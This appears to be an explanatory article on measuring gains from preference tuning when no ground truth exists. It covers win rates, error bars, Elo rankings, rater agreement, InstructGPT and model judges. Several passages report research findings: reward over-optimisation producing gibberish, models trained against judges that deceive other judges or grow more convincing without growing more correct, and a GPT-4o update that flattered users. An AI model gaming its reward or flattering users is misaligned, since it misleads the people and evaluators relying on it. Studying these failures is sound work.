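# Measuring improvement from preference tuning when no ground truth exists

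## Preference tuning and the win rate

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a large language model learns from judgments that one answer to a request is better than another. It comes after the model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus and then to answer requests by imitating example answers. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made famous.

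In preference tuning, developers collect prompts, have a model write two or more answers to each, and ask a person or another language model which answer is better. In RLHF, they use these comparisons to train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score. The reward model learns to score the preferred answer above the rejected one. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the stored pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a reward model or new answers. After either method, someone has to test whether the new model is better than the previous one.

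A preferred answer may not be correct. Raters pick the better of the answers they are shown, and all of them may be wrong (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

### Requests without an answer key

Some improvements are easy to check. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, has short answers, so a program can compare a model's answers with the key and report the share that are correct. The key is ground truth because it exists independently of any rater and anyone can check a judgment against it.

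Poems and advice have no answer key to grade them against. Lambert asked two models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed both results without saying which was better. If someone asks for advice because they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow, one answer might recommend a few practice runs, some sleep and less worrying, while another might begin with sympathy and suggest a single run-through. Neither answer is false, and people will differ over which they would want to receive.

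A program can sometimes check only part of a request. If a user asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, a program can check the first letters but not whether the poem is good.

When a program can check the result, developers now tend to train on that check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes preference tuning as a matter of "taste" and notes that developers often skip it for such tasks. More general recipes keep it for tasks that a program can't check. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that starts early with maths and code, where rewards are hard to cheat. Training against a reward model, which targets open-ended quality, comes last because that reward is the easiest to game and the team wanted to keep the model's exposure to it as short as possible.

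### Comparisons by people and by models

Without an answer key, the usual way to measure improvement is to collect more comparisons. In a side-by-side comparison, a person sees two answers to one prompt and judges which is better. Some forms offer five options, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Others offer eight options and no tie. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce even the finer scales to a plain preference before training on them.

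Human comparisons are slow and expensive. Lambert's example of a smaller contract for preference data costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. A cheaper alternative is a model judge, a language model prompted to compare or score answers. It can judge thousands of pairs without a labelling contract, but it has its own biases, such as position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears.

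Evaluators summarize the verdicts from either method as a win rate against one opponent or a ranking of many models. Arena, a website where the public votes on pairs of answers, is the best-known source of such rankings.

### The win rate

A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins against a named opponent, with a tie usually worth half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

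Suppose a new model is compared with its predecessor on 500 prompts and gets 225 wins, 100 ties and 175 losses. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate is 275/500, or 55%. Excluding ties gives 225/400, or about 56%. Counting only outright wins gives 225/500, or 45%, and a careless reader would conclude that the new model is worse. Evaluators should therefore state how they count ties.

A win rate depends on the prompts, the opponent and the rater as well as the model. The final Rufus-Air model won 89% of comparisons on a set of hard prompts and 53% on creative writing, with the same opponent (GPT-4-0314, a model from 2023) and the same judge, so neither number alone measures the model's quality.

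Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that the win rate is nonetheless the right thing to compute. They set two conditions on any score for a model that learns from preferences. For one prompt and one fixed pair of answers, the score must rise with the probability that raters prefer the model's answer. Every prompt and every answer must also count in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that only the win rate, or a version of it that rescales the preference probabilities, meets both conditions. Other common measures do not. For example, developers often check how well a model ranks the answers in a stored set of pairs, but the model may hardly ever write those answers itself.

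However, the proof shows how to add up the raters' preferences without establishing whether they preferred the right things.

### Sampling error

A win rate on 500 prompts is an estimate of what the win rate would be over all prompts of that kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics, which are standard in other sciences and which evaluations of language models have often left out. For a win rate p over n independent comparisons, the standard error is

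SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. For 55% on 500 prompts the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45/500), or about 2.2 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 50.6% to 59.4%. The new model is probably better than its predecessor in the eyes of these raters, but perhaps by very little. (The formula assumes that every comparison is a win or a loss. Ties shrink the spread, so with 100 ties the standard error is nearer 2.0 points.)

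Small improvements need far more data. The number of comparisons required to detect a gap δ from an even 50% is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / δ²

where 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5% and 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test will find a real gap of that size four times in five. A true win rate of 55% takes about 780 comparisons. A true 52% takes about 4,900. Developers who run a few hundred prompts after each change to a model are mostly unable to see improvements of a point or two, and *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, cites earlier work that found standard test sets too small for many of the gaps that researchers report as significant.

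These figures are also optimistic because they assume independent comparisons. If five raters each judge the same 100 prompts, the 500 verdicts still cover only 100 prompts. Miller recommends computing the standard error over groups of related items. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, this made the standard error about three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If the error in the example above were half its true size, the correct interval would run from about 46% to 64%, which includes 50%, so the result would no longer be good evidence of improvement.

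A comparison of two win rates is subject to the sampling error in both. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that GPT-4 as judge gave DPO a win rate of about 61%, against 57% for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older reinforcement learning algorithm. If each figure had come from a separate set of 500 prompts, the four-point gap would have a margin of error of about six points either way. The evaluator can reduce this margin by giving both models the same prompts and analysing the difference prompt by prompt, since prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. In Miller's worked example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance by a third without requiring more prompts.

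### From win rates to rankings

With twenty models there are 190 possible pairings, and few evaluators will collect enough comparisons for each. The usual way out is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each contestant one strength number r and derives the chance of winning from the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Leaderboards mostly stretch the numbers onto a scale familiar from chess, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

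P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(R_A − R_B)/400)

On the Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another has a 64% chance of winning a comparison between them. A 35-point gap can look like a clear lead in a table, but it means only a 55% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating would not change them.

The model's simplicity depends on strong assumptions. It gives each contestant a single strength that doesn't vary with the prompt or the rater, and its basic form doesn't allow ties. It also constrains how the probabilities relate to each other. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, Zhang and Ranganath calculate that A must beat C about 77.8% of the time. Real preferences don't have to follow this rule and can even be circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. *Measuring all the noises of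 LLM Evals* (2025) similarly argues that reducing all the pairwise results to one number per model necessarily loses information. A reader who cares about two particular models is better off using their head-to-head results, if there are enough of them.

Preference tuning uses the same formula. To fit a standard reward model, developers treat two answers as the contestants and the reward model's scores as their strengths, and they minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice. If the two scores are equal, the formula gives the preferred answer a 50% chance and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. Developers therefore already assume a single scale of quality during training, before anyone compiles a leaderboard.

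### Agreement between raters

All of this takes the verdicts at face value. A first check on them is whether two raters who see the same pairs choose the same answers. Raw agreement is misleading here, because two people who toss coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs, with no ties:

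| | Rater 2 prefers A | Rater 2 prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1 prefers A** | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| **Rater 1 prefers B** | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 45 + 25 = 70 of the 100 pairs. Each prefers A 60% of the time, so by chance they would both pick A in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases and both pick B in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, for a chance agreement rate of 52%. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.38, which indicates much weaker agreement than the 70% figure suggests.

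Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one model is much stronger. If two raters each prefer the stronger model in 90 of 100 cases, and their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, and kappa will be zero. Audits of model judges, such as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), report kappa alongside plain accuracy.

### Reliability and validity

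High agreement shows that a measurement is reliable, meaning that repeating it gives the same result, but not that it is valid, meaning that it captures what it is supposed to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from the social sciences and ties it to two kinds of error. Random error makes verdicts vary from one repetition to the next, which hurts reliability, while systematic error pushes them all in one direction, which hurts validity. More data averages out only the random error. If a judge's bias toward long answers adds three points to a wordy model's win rate, 50,000 comparisons will produce a very narrow interval around a number that is three points too high.

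Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a judge that is merely stable to a thermometer stuck on one reading. They tested seven model judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the wording, while others changed what the text claimed, and human annotators decided which way the verdict should move. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered, so they would have passed a test of stability alone. This is one rather specialised task, and judges may be better at detecting faults in a poem or a piece of advice.

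The usual evidence that a model judge is valid is that it agrees with people. Chehbouni and colleagues accept this as one kind of evidence among several, but object that it is only as good as the human judgments behind it, which researchers have often collected with vague instructions and shifting criteria. Chen and colleagues add that a predictor that uses only surface form could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, an early benchmark of open-ended conversation. A judge could therefore agree with people about two times in three without considering the content of the answers. This doesn't prove that appearances swayed the voters, since better answers may also tend to look different.

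### Training and grading on the same kind of judgment

In preference tuning, the judgments that train the model and the judgments that grade it are of the same kind, whereas the answer key to a maths test is connected to the training signal only in that both are correct. If the aim is to write answers that people prefer, asking new people about new prompts is a fair test of whether the training worked, except where the two sets of judgments share errors. If the raters who supplied the training data slightly overvalued confident prose, the model will learn to write it, and graders with the same bias will record an improvement.

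The last stage of Rufus-Air's training is a typical current case. The team trained the model against Skywork-Reward-V2, a publicly available reward model, and measured its win rate with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge. The win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The share of correct answers on the 2025 AIME stayed at 90.0%, which is good evidence that this stage did not damage the model's maths. The evidence that its writing improved comes from a single model judge, and Chang and colleagues did not repeat the grading with others. The 14-point gain is probably not noise, but we don't know how much of it another judge, or a person, would have seen.

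The models used for training and grading here were at least different, but one model can do both. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1 picked the winners and losers in 125,000 of the preference pairs used to train OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. GPT-4.1 is also the default judge for the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark, which the Rufus-Air team used with a different judge.

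Optimising hard against a judge can make the problem much worse. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model trained this way reached very high win rates with answers that also deceived other model judges. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a model on school maths problems while hiding the answer key from the judge. The judge's approval rose, but the share of correct answers stayed the same. Zhou could detect this only because the problems had an answer key. With a poem or a piece of advice, an evaluator would have seen only the rise in approval.

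## Paid human raters: InstructGPT and later tests

Two OpenAI projects set the pattern for measuring preference tuning with paid raters. One trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and the other produced InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Researchers had usually graded summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that ROUGE agreed with their raters on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models without preference tuning. For summaries from a tuned model, agreement fell to about 50%, the rate expected by chance. The team therefore relied on human comparisons for both training and grading.

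In an earlier project, raters had liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor. Stiennon and colleagues tried to prevent this by managing their raters closely. They hired freelancers through Upwork and two labelling companies, paid them by the hour, and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers' choices. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to style. Before seeing the post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean, because someone who has already read the post may not notice that a summary is ambiguous. Then they marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

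The main test compared each model's summary of a Reddit post with the summary the post's author had written. Raters preferred the summary from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in 61% of comparisons. They preferred the summary from a model about ten times its size, which had only learned to imitate human summaries, in 43%. Since both figures are win rates over human writers, the evidence for preference tuning is the gap between them. Some of the gain came from longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of the tuned model's advantage among models with 6.7 billion parameters.

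On one subset of comparisons, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Stricter hiring could hardly have improved on that. Many of the choices were hard. In one case, seven raters split four to three between two summaries of a post by a bride anxious about shopping for a dress. One summary covered more of the post but got a detail wrong, and the other was accurate but missed the point.

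### Reward over-optimisation

A reward model can score any number of answers at once, so it is tempting to treat a rising reward score as evidence of improvement. Stiennon and colleagues tested whether that is safe. Their training maximised

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score for summary y of post x, π is the probability that the model in training gives to that summary, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The second term is a penalty for drifting towards text that the original model would rarely have produced, and β sets its strength. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point.

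They trained a series of models with different values of the penalty coefficient β and had raters compare the models' summaries with the human ones. With a strong penalty, the summaries improved. As the penalty weakened, the reward model predicted further gains, but the raters' preference levelled off and then fell, so that higher reward scores eventually went with lower human preference.

The models the team finally used had KL divergences of 14 and 18 from their starting points. At a divergence of 250, the summaries were close to gibberish. The over-optimised model's summary about a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with a plea for help. The model produced much the same complaint about a broken fridge and an unpleasant roommate.

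The reward model was trained on a narrow range of mostly sensible summaries, which did not prepare it to score text like this. About two thirds of the posts concerned relationships, where people often want advice. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts that did not ask for advice, the smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher about two times in three. This may explain the begging, but the link is a guess because the over-optimised model was trained against an earlier reward model.

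A higher reward score therefore doesn't prove that the answers have improved, because the score keeps rising after they start to get worse. In this experiment, only new human comparisons showed when that decline began.

### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to almost anything OpenAI's customers typed into a web page for trying out its models. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, ranked outputs for the reward model and carried out the main evaluation. A screening test measured how well candidates recognised sensitive text and how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

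The raters' instructions changed between training and evaluation. Raters put helpfulness to the user first while producing training data, but usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. For borderline cases in that evaluation, they asked themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts the team had not used in training.

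Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the untuned model of the same size, in 85% of comparisons, plus or minus 3 points. This well-known figure overstates the effect of preference tuning. InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a well-chosen prompt containing examples. It was about 73% against a version of GPT-3 that had learned to imitate the contractors' example answers but had no preference tuning. The 73% figure comes closest to isolating what the preference judgments added. The effect is still large, and raters preferred even an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

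Pairs of raters agreed 72.6% of the time. If they chose each side equally often, that corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.45, so one rater's verdict on one pair of outputs is weak evidence. Most comparisons had only one rater because of cost. The overall win rate across many prompts is much more reliable.

### The check with new raters

A model trained on the choices of 40 people might learn only what those 40 people like. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters who had supplied no training data. The new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. The team also split the original raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the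 held-out group, so individual taste made a difference of only about three percentage points.

This is good evidence that InstructGPT's win rate did not depend on the quirks of particular raters. It does much less to rule out mistakes that both groups shared. The new raters came from the same vendors and could have had the same weakness for confident prose. They were also judging answers to other people's requests, so they could misread what the customer wanted in the same ways. (The new raters had not taken the screening test, yet they agreed with each other more often, 77.3% of the time. Whatever the test achieved, it apparently did not make verdicts more uniform.)

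The check could also miss the researchers' own preferences. InstructGPT tended to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to hedge because they had told raters to reward humility. New raters with the same guidance might well have rewarded hedging too.

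Some of the other evidence is less vulnerable to this problem. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summaries, raters found invented material in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. Raters can check for invented material by comparing the answer with the text, whatever they think of the answer's style.

### Confident answers hide errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested one of these possible shared mistakes directly. They had five models respond to requests for summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used a hidden instruction to make some answers sound cautious and others authoritative. Crowdworkers then marked each answer for factual and other errors without seeing the hidden instruction. Hosking and colleagues checked a sample of about 300 answers more carefully themselves. Leaving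 out refusals, the share of answers marked as factually wrong was:

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two columns rank the styles in opposite orders. Crowdworkers judged the assertive answers the most accurate, while the careful check found the most errors in them. With only about 60 answers in each style, the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be partly chance, but the 22-point gap in the last row is too large to be explained by chance alone. Hosking and colleagues knew what they were testing, which could have biased their column, but such bias is less likely to affect the marking of factual errors than most judgments of quality.

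Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the same answers, and their scores correlated at 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness. The correlation doesn't show that confidence raised the scores, since better answers may also sound more confident. In a separate experiment on 900 answers, factual errors lowered quality scores much less than refusals did. Together, these results suggest that raters often miss factual errors in confident answers and don't penalise them heavily when they do notice. Tuning on such ratings can teach a model to sound confident, much as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had learned to flatter users.

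### What raters expect

Raters may also judge a model by its reputation. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six GPT or Claude models on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. Participants first saw a page describing their model. The description was accurate for a third of them, while the rest saw a description of a stronger or weaker model from the same family.

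Before using the model, people who had read the inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the deflated one. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but remained. The description had no significant effect on the quality of people's work, as graded by GPT-5, but a stronger underlying model improved it.

Morabito and colleagues also report that changes in people's impressions of the model were related to whether it had met their expectations, but almost unrelated to the quality of its work. The finding about quality is less convincing because the study measured quality with GPT-5's grades, which had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those of human graders. The human graders agreed with each other no better. Noise in the grades would make the effect of quality look smaller, so quality may have influenced impressions more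 than the analysis could detect.

The study also had people rate a single named model rather than compare two unlabelled answers, but Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to the preference data behind public leaderboards. In a side-by-side comparison, an evaluator can remove most of the effect by hiding the models' names, though position on the screen can still sway people. Raters can sometimes identify the models anyway. In a blind comparison of professional work, discussed next, OpenAI's models were recognisable by their em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

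### Expert graders

The evidence above can be criticised for relying on crowdworkers. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses professionals instead. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts graded models on 220 of them. Typical tasks include preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The experts in the project had 14 years of experience on average. A grader from the relevant occupation saw the request, the reference files and unlabelled pieces of work, including one by a human professional, then ranked the pieces and gave written reasons. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

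The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 was more accurate, while Claude did better on appearance, including formatting and slide layout. Appearance is a legitimate part of professional work, but how much it contributes to a model's success can't be determined from a single win rate. Prompting GPT-5 to check its files and formatting raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

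Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. That is no higher than the figures for contractors:

| Raters | Material | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Summaries | 72% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Researchers | Summaries | 73% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Screened contractors | Answers to customers | 72.6% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Unscreened contractors | Answers to customers | 77.3% | Ouyang and colleagues |
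| Occupational experts | Professional work | 71% | Patwardhan and colleagues |

The rows are not directly comparable, because agreement depends heavily on how different the two answers are. In the summarisation project, it ranged from about 65% to 85% depending on the raters and the difficulty of the pairs. Two raters agreed 70.8% of the time on pairs from the untuned 6.7-billion-parameter model, but only 60.4% of the time on pairs from its tuned version. The second figure has a standard error of 5.9 points, so the drop may be chance, though it would make sense if better models produce answers that are harder to choose between. GDPval's experts may be more discerning than the contractors and still agree less often because their task is harder.

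Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. They offer it as a cheaper option but not a full substitute. Other researchers have since used GDPval's tasks with general-purpose model judges. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), such a judge matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%, with wins and ties counted as one category. That is about the same as the experts' agreement with each other, but with so few comparisons the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 87%.

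### Do experts and better instructions solve the problem?

They help a lot with factual errors. When Hosking and colleagues carefully checked assertive answers, they found errors about eleven times as often as their crowdworkers did. But better instructions alone were not enough, since the crowdworkers had already been told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The crowdworkers earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. GDPval's experts had knowledge that crowdworkers lack, but they also had over an hour.

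Detailed instructions also have a drawback. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who first checked an answer against a list of errors gave overall scores that followed the list more closely than those of raters who used their own criteria. This is useful if the list contains what matters, but it also means the evaluator is measuring something closer to the list-writer's preferences, as probably happened with InstructGPT's hedging.

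There is less reason to think that experience protects people from the influence of their expectations. In the study by Morabito and colleagues, frequent chatbot users were as susceptible to the descriptions as everyone else. Hiding the model's name addresses this problem more directly than hiring better raters.

Experts also disagree with each other. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings. Combining verdicts can reduce this noise. In the summarisation project, the majority choice of three raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. Researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time, but discussion can produce a consensus that is wrong. Some disagreement also reflects lasting differences in what people want, which training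 will not remove.

Even high agreement among raters would not show that they are right. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers agreed fairly well about which answers contained factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. Experts could also agree and be wrong, so GDPval's 71% agreement rate doesn't show whether confident prose misleads professionals less than it misleads crowdworkers. A test like that of Hosking and colleagues, with expert graders and deliberately planted errors, could show whether it does.

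Expert grading is probably the best available measure for work that takes skill to judge, but few developers can use it routinely. For each model, GDPval collected nine comparisons on each of only 220 tasks. At over an hour each, those 1,980 comparisons took about 2,000 hours of professional time. A developer who wants to know by tomorrow whether a small change to a model helped needs a faster method.

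## A language model as judge: MT-Bench and the 2026 audit of 21 judges

A developer can get a win rate from a model judge within a day. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) popularised the method and tested it against human raters.

### How a model judge works

The evaluator writes a prompt instructing the judge. Zheng and colleagues told theirs to be impartial and to pick the assistant that better followed the user's instructions. They listed six things to consider, including accuracy, creativity and level of detail, and warned the judge not to let the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names affect its decision. A program inserts the user's question and the two answers, labeled A and B, below these instructions. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a code that means A, B or tie. The program reads the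 code, sends the same request again with the answers in the opposite order, and combines the two verdicts.

The program can only count verdicts it can read. Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, failed to use the requested format in at least 22.5% of trials. This problem has mostly gone away. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) reports readable verdicts from three recent judges at least 99.8% of the time.

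An evaluator can also ask the judge to score one answer at a time from 1 to 10. This takes fewer calls when comparing many models, but it produces more ties and can miss small differences. For questions with a definite solution, the evaluator can add a reference answer to the prompt. Without a reference answer, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a maths question in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve the problem first and then showed it that solution while it judged, the failures fell to 3 in 20. This doesn't help with tasks that have no definite solution, such as writing a poem.

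### GPT-4 and human raters

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models, which ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a model with no training in following instructions. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, and had GPT-4 judge the pairs in both orders. On the opening questions, the rates of agreement were:

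| | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Random verdicts | 33% | 50% |

The right-hand column became the standard argument for model judges because GPT-4 seemed to agree with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. But the 85% in that column covers only 859 votes, while the 66% covers 1,343. In the 36% of votes it leaves out, the person or GPT-4 called a tie, or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which Zheng and colleagues also counted as a tie.

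GPT-4 seldom chose the opposite winner from the person, but the two often disagreed about whether either answer was better. They disagreed on roughly 460 votes. In about 130 they chose opposite winners, and in the other 330 or so only one of them chose a winner.

The comparison with human agreement also flatters GPT-4 a little. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two people out of three. Any judge that tends to give the most popular verdict will look more agreeable than a typical person. Zheng and colleagues calculated that the majority verdict itself would match individual people 81% of the time with ties and 90% without. GPT-4 came fairly close to that second figure and fell well short of the first. (Both ceilings are somewhat too high, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.)

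When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers sometimes showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had probably missed something that the explanation mentioned. Others may have found it persuasive because it was fluent, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two reasons.

Agreement was higher when the answers differed more, as it was among human raters. Excluding ties, agreement was about 70% for pairs of models with similar win rates and nearly 100% for pairs with the most unequal win rates.

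### Position bias

In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It preferred the first because it was "more detailed". When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 preferred the other one for the same reason.

To measure position bias, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice and showed the judges each pair of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, favoured whichever answer came first in 30.0%, and favoured whichever came second in 5.0%. Claude-v1 was consistent in only 23.8%. The prompt's warning against position bias seems to have had little effect, since removing it, along with the request for an explanation, lowered GPT-4's consistency only to 62.5%. GPT-4 was least consistent on open-ended questions. Its verdict stayed the same in 86%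 of cases for maths and coding, but in 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities.

A verdict might also change because the judge is erratic and would have changed its mind anyway. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, separated the two causes in a study of 15 judges with more than 150,000 judgments. They used MT-Bench and DevBench, a set of software-development tasks, and took three measurements:

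- Repetition stability is how often a judge gives its most common verdict when it sees the same pair in the same order several times.
- Position consistency is how often the judge picks the same answer after a swap.
- Preference fairness is the direction of the bias, from −1 for a judge that always picks the first answer to 1 for one that always picks the second.

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 had a repetition stability of 0.97 and a position consistency of 0.82. It almost always gave the same verdict when nothing changed, so most of its reversals came from swapping the order of the answers. On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku had a repetition stability of 0.90, but it kept the same verdict after a swap only 23% of the time.

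The direction of the bias could change with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no bias on MT-Bench but clearly favored the second answer on DevBench, while GPT-4 slightly favored the first on DevBench. An evaluator therefore can't measure a judge's bias on one set of tasks and subtract it on another.

### Why close answers are the problem

Position bias matters most when two answers are close in quality. Suppose a judge scores answer X above answer Y by a margin q, and adds a bonus b to whichever answer comes first. X then leads by q + b when it comes first and by q − b when it comes second. If q is larger than b, X wins in both orders and the bias doesn't change the verdict. If q is smaller than b, whichever answer comes first wins, so swapping the order flips the verdict.

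Zheng and colleagues' results fit this account. GPT-4's verdicts were consistent in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but in only 67.5% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern across many more models, though their scoring method produces part of it. They measured the quality gap between two models by how far the judge's own win rate was from 50%, and counted every flipped verdict as half a win. If a judge is consistent in only 60% of cases, the win rate must fall between 20% and 80%, however different the answers are. Low consistency would therefore go with small measured gaps even if real differences in quality had no effect on consistency. Zheng and colleagues' three pairs are better evidence because we know without a model judge that LLaMA-13B was the weakest.

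Gondara and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate b directly. They had judges compare answers in both orders, on a scale from −2 to 2, and separated the effect of the answers themselves from the effect of their positions. On identical inputs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B favoured the second position by 0.33 points, and a small Nemotron model favoured the first by 0.89.

The judges also compared an answer with itself. DeepSeek correctly called a tie in 95.8% of these trials, even though it showed a clear position bias when the answers differed. This casts doubt on the finding in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) that position bias had become negligible in five judges, with scores of 0.04 or less, because that study tested them on identical answers. The judges of 2023 also passed that test, but still changed their verdicts when two similar answers were swapped.

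When a developer compares a preference-tuned model with last week's version, the two answers are often nearly equal in quality, so their order in the judge's prompt can decide many of the verdicts.

### What swapping does to the win rate

Suppose a judge compares a new model with its predecessor on 500 prompts, in both orders. It prefers the new model both times on 180 prompts and the old model both times on 120. On the other 200, it picks whichever answer comes first. The win rate then depends on the procedure:

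| Procedure | New model's win rate |
|---|---|
| New model always first | 76% |
| New model always second | 36% |
| Both orders, a flip counts as half a win | 56% |
| Both orders, flips left out | 60% |

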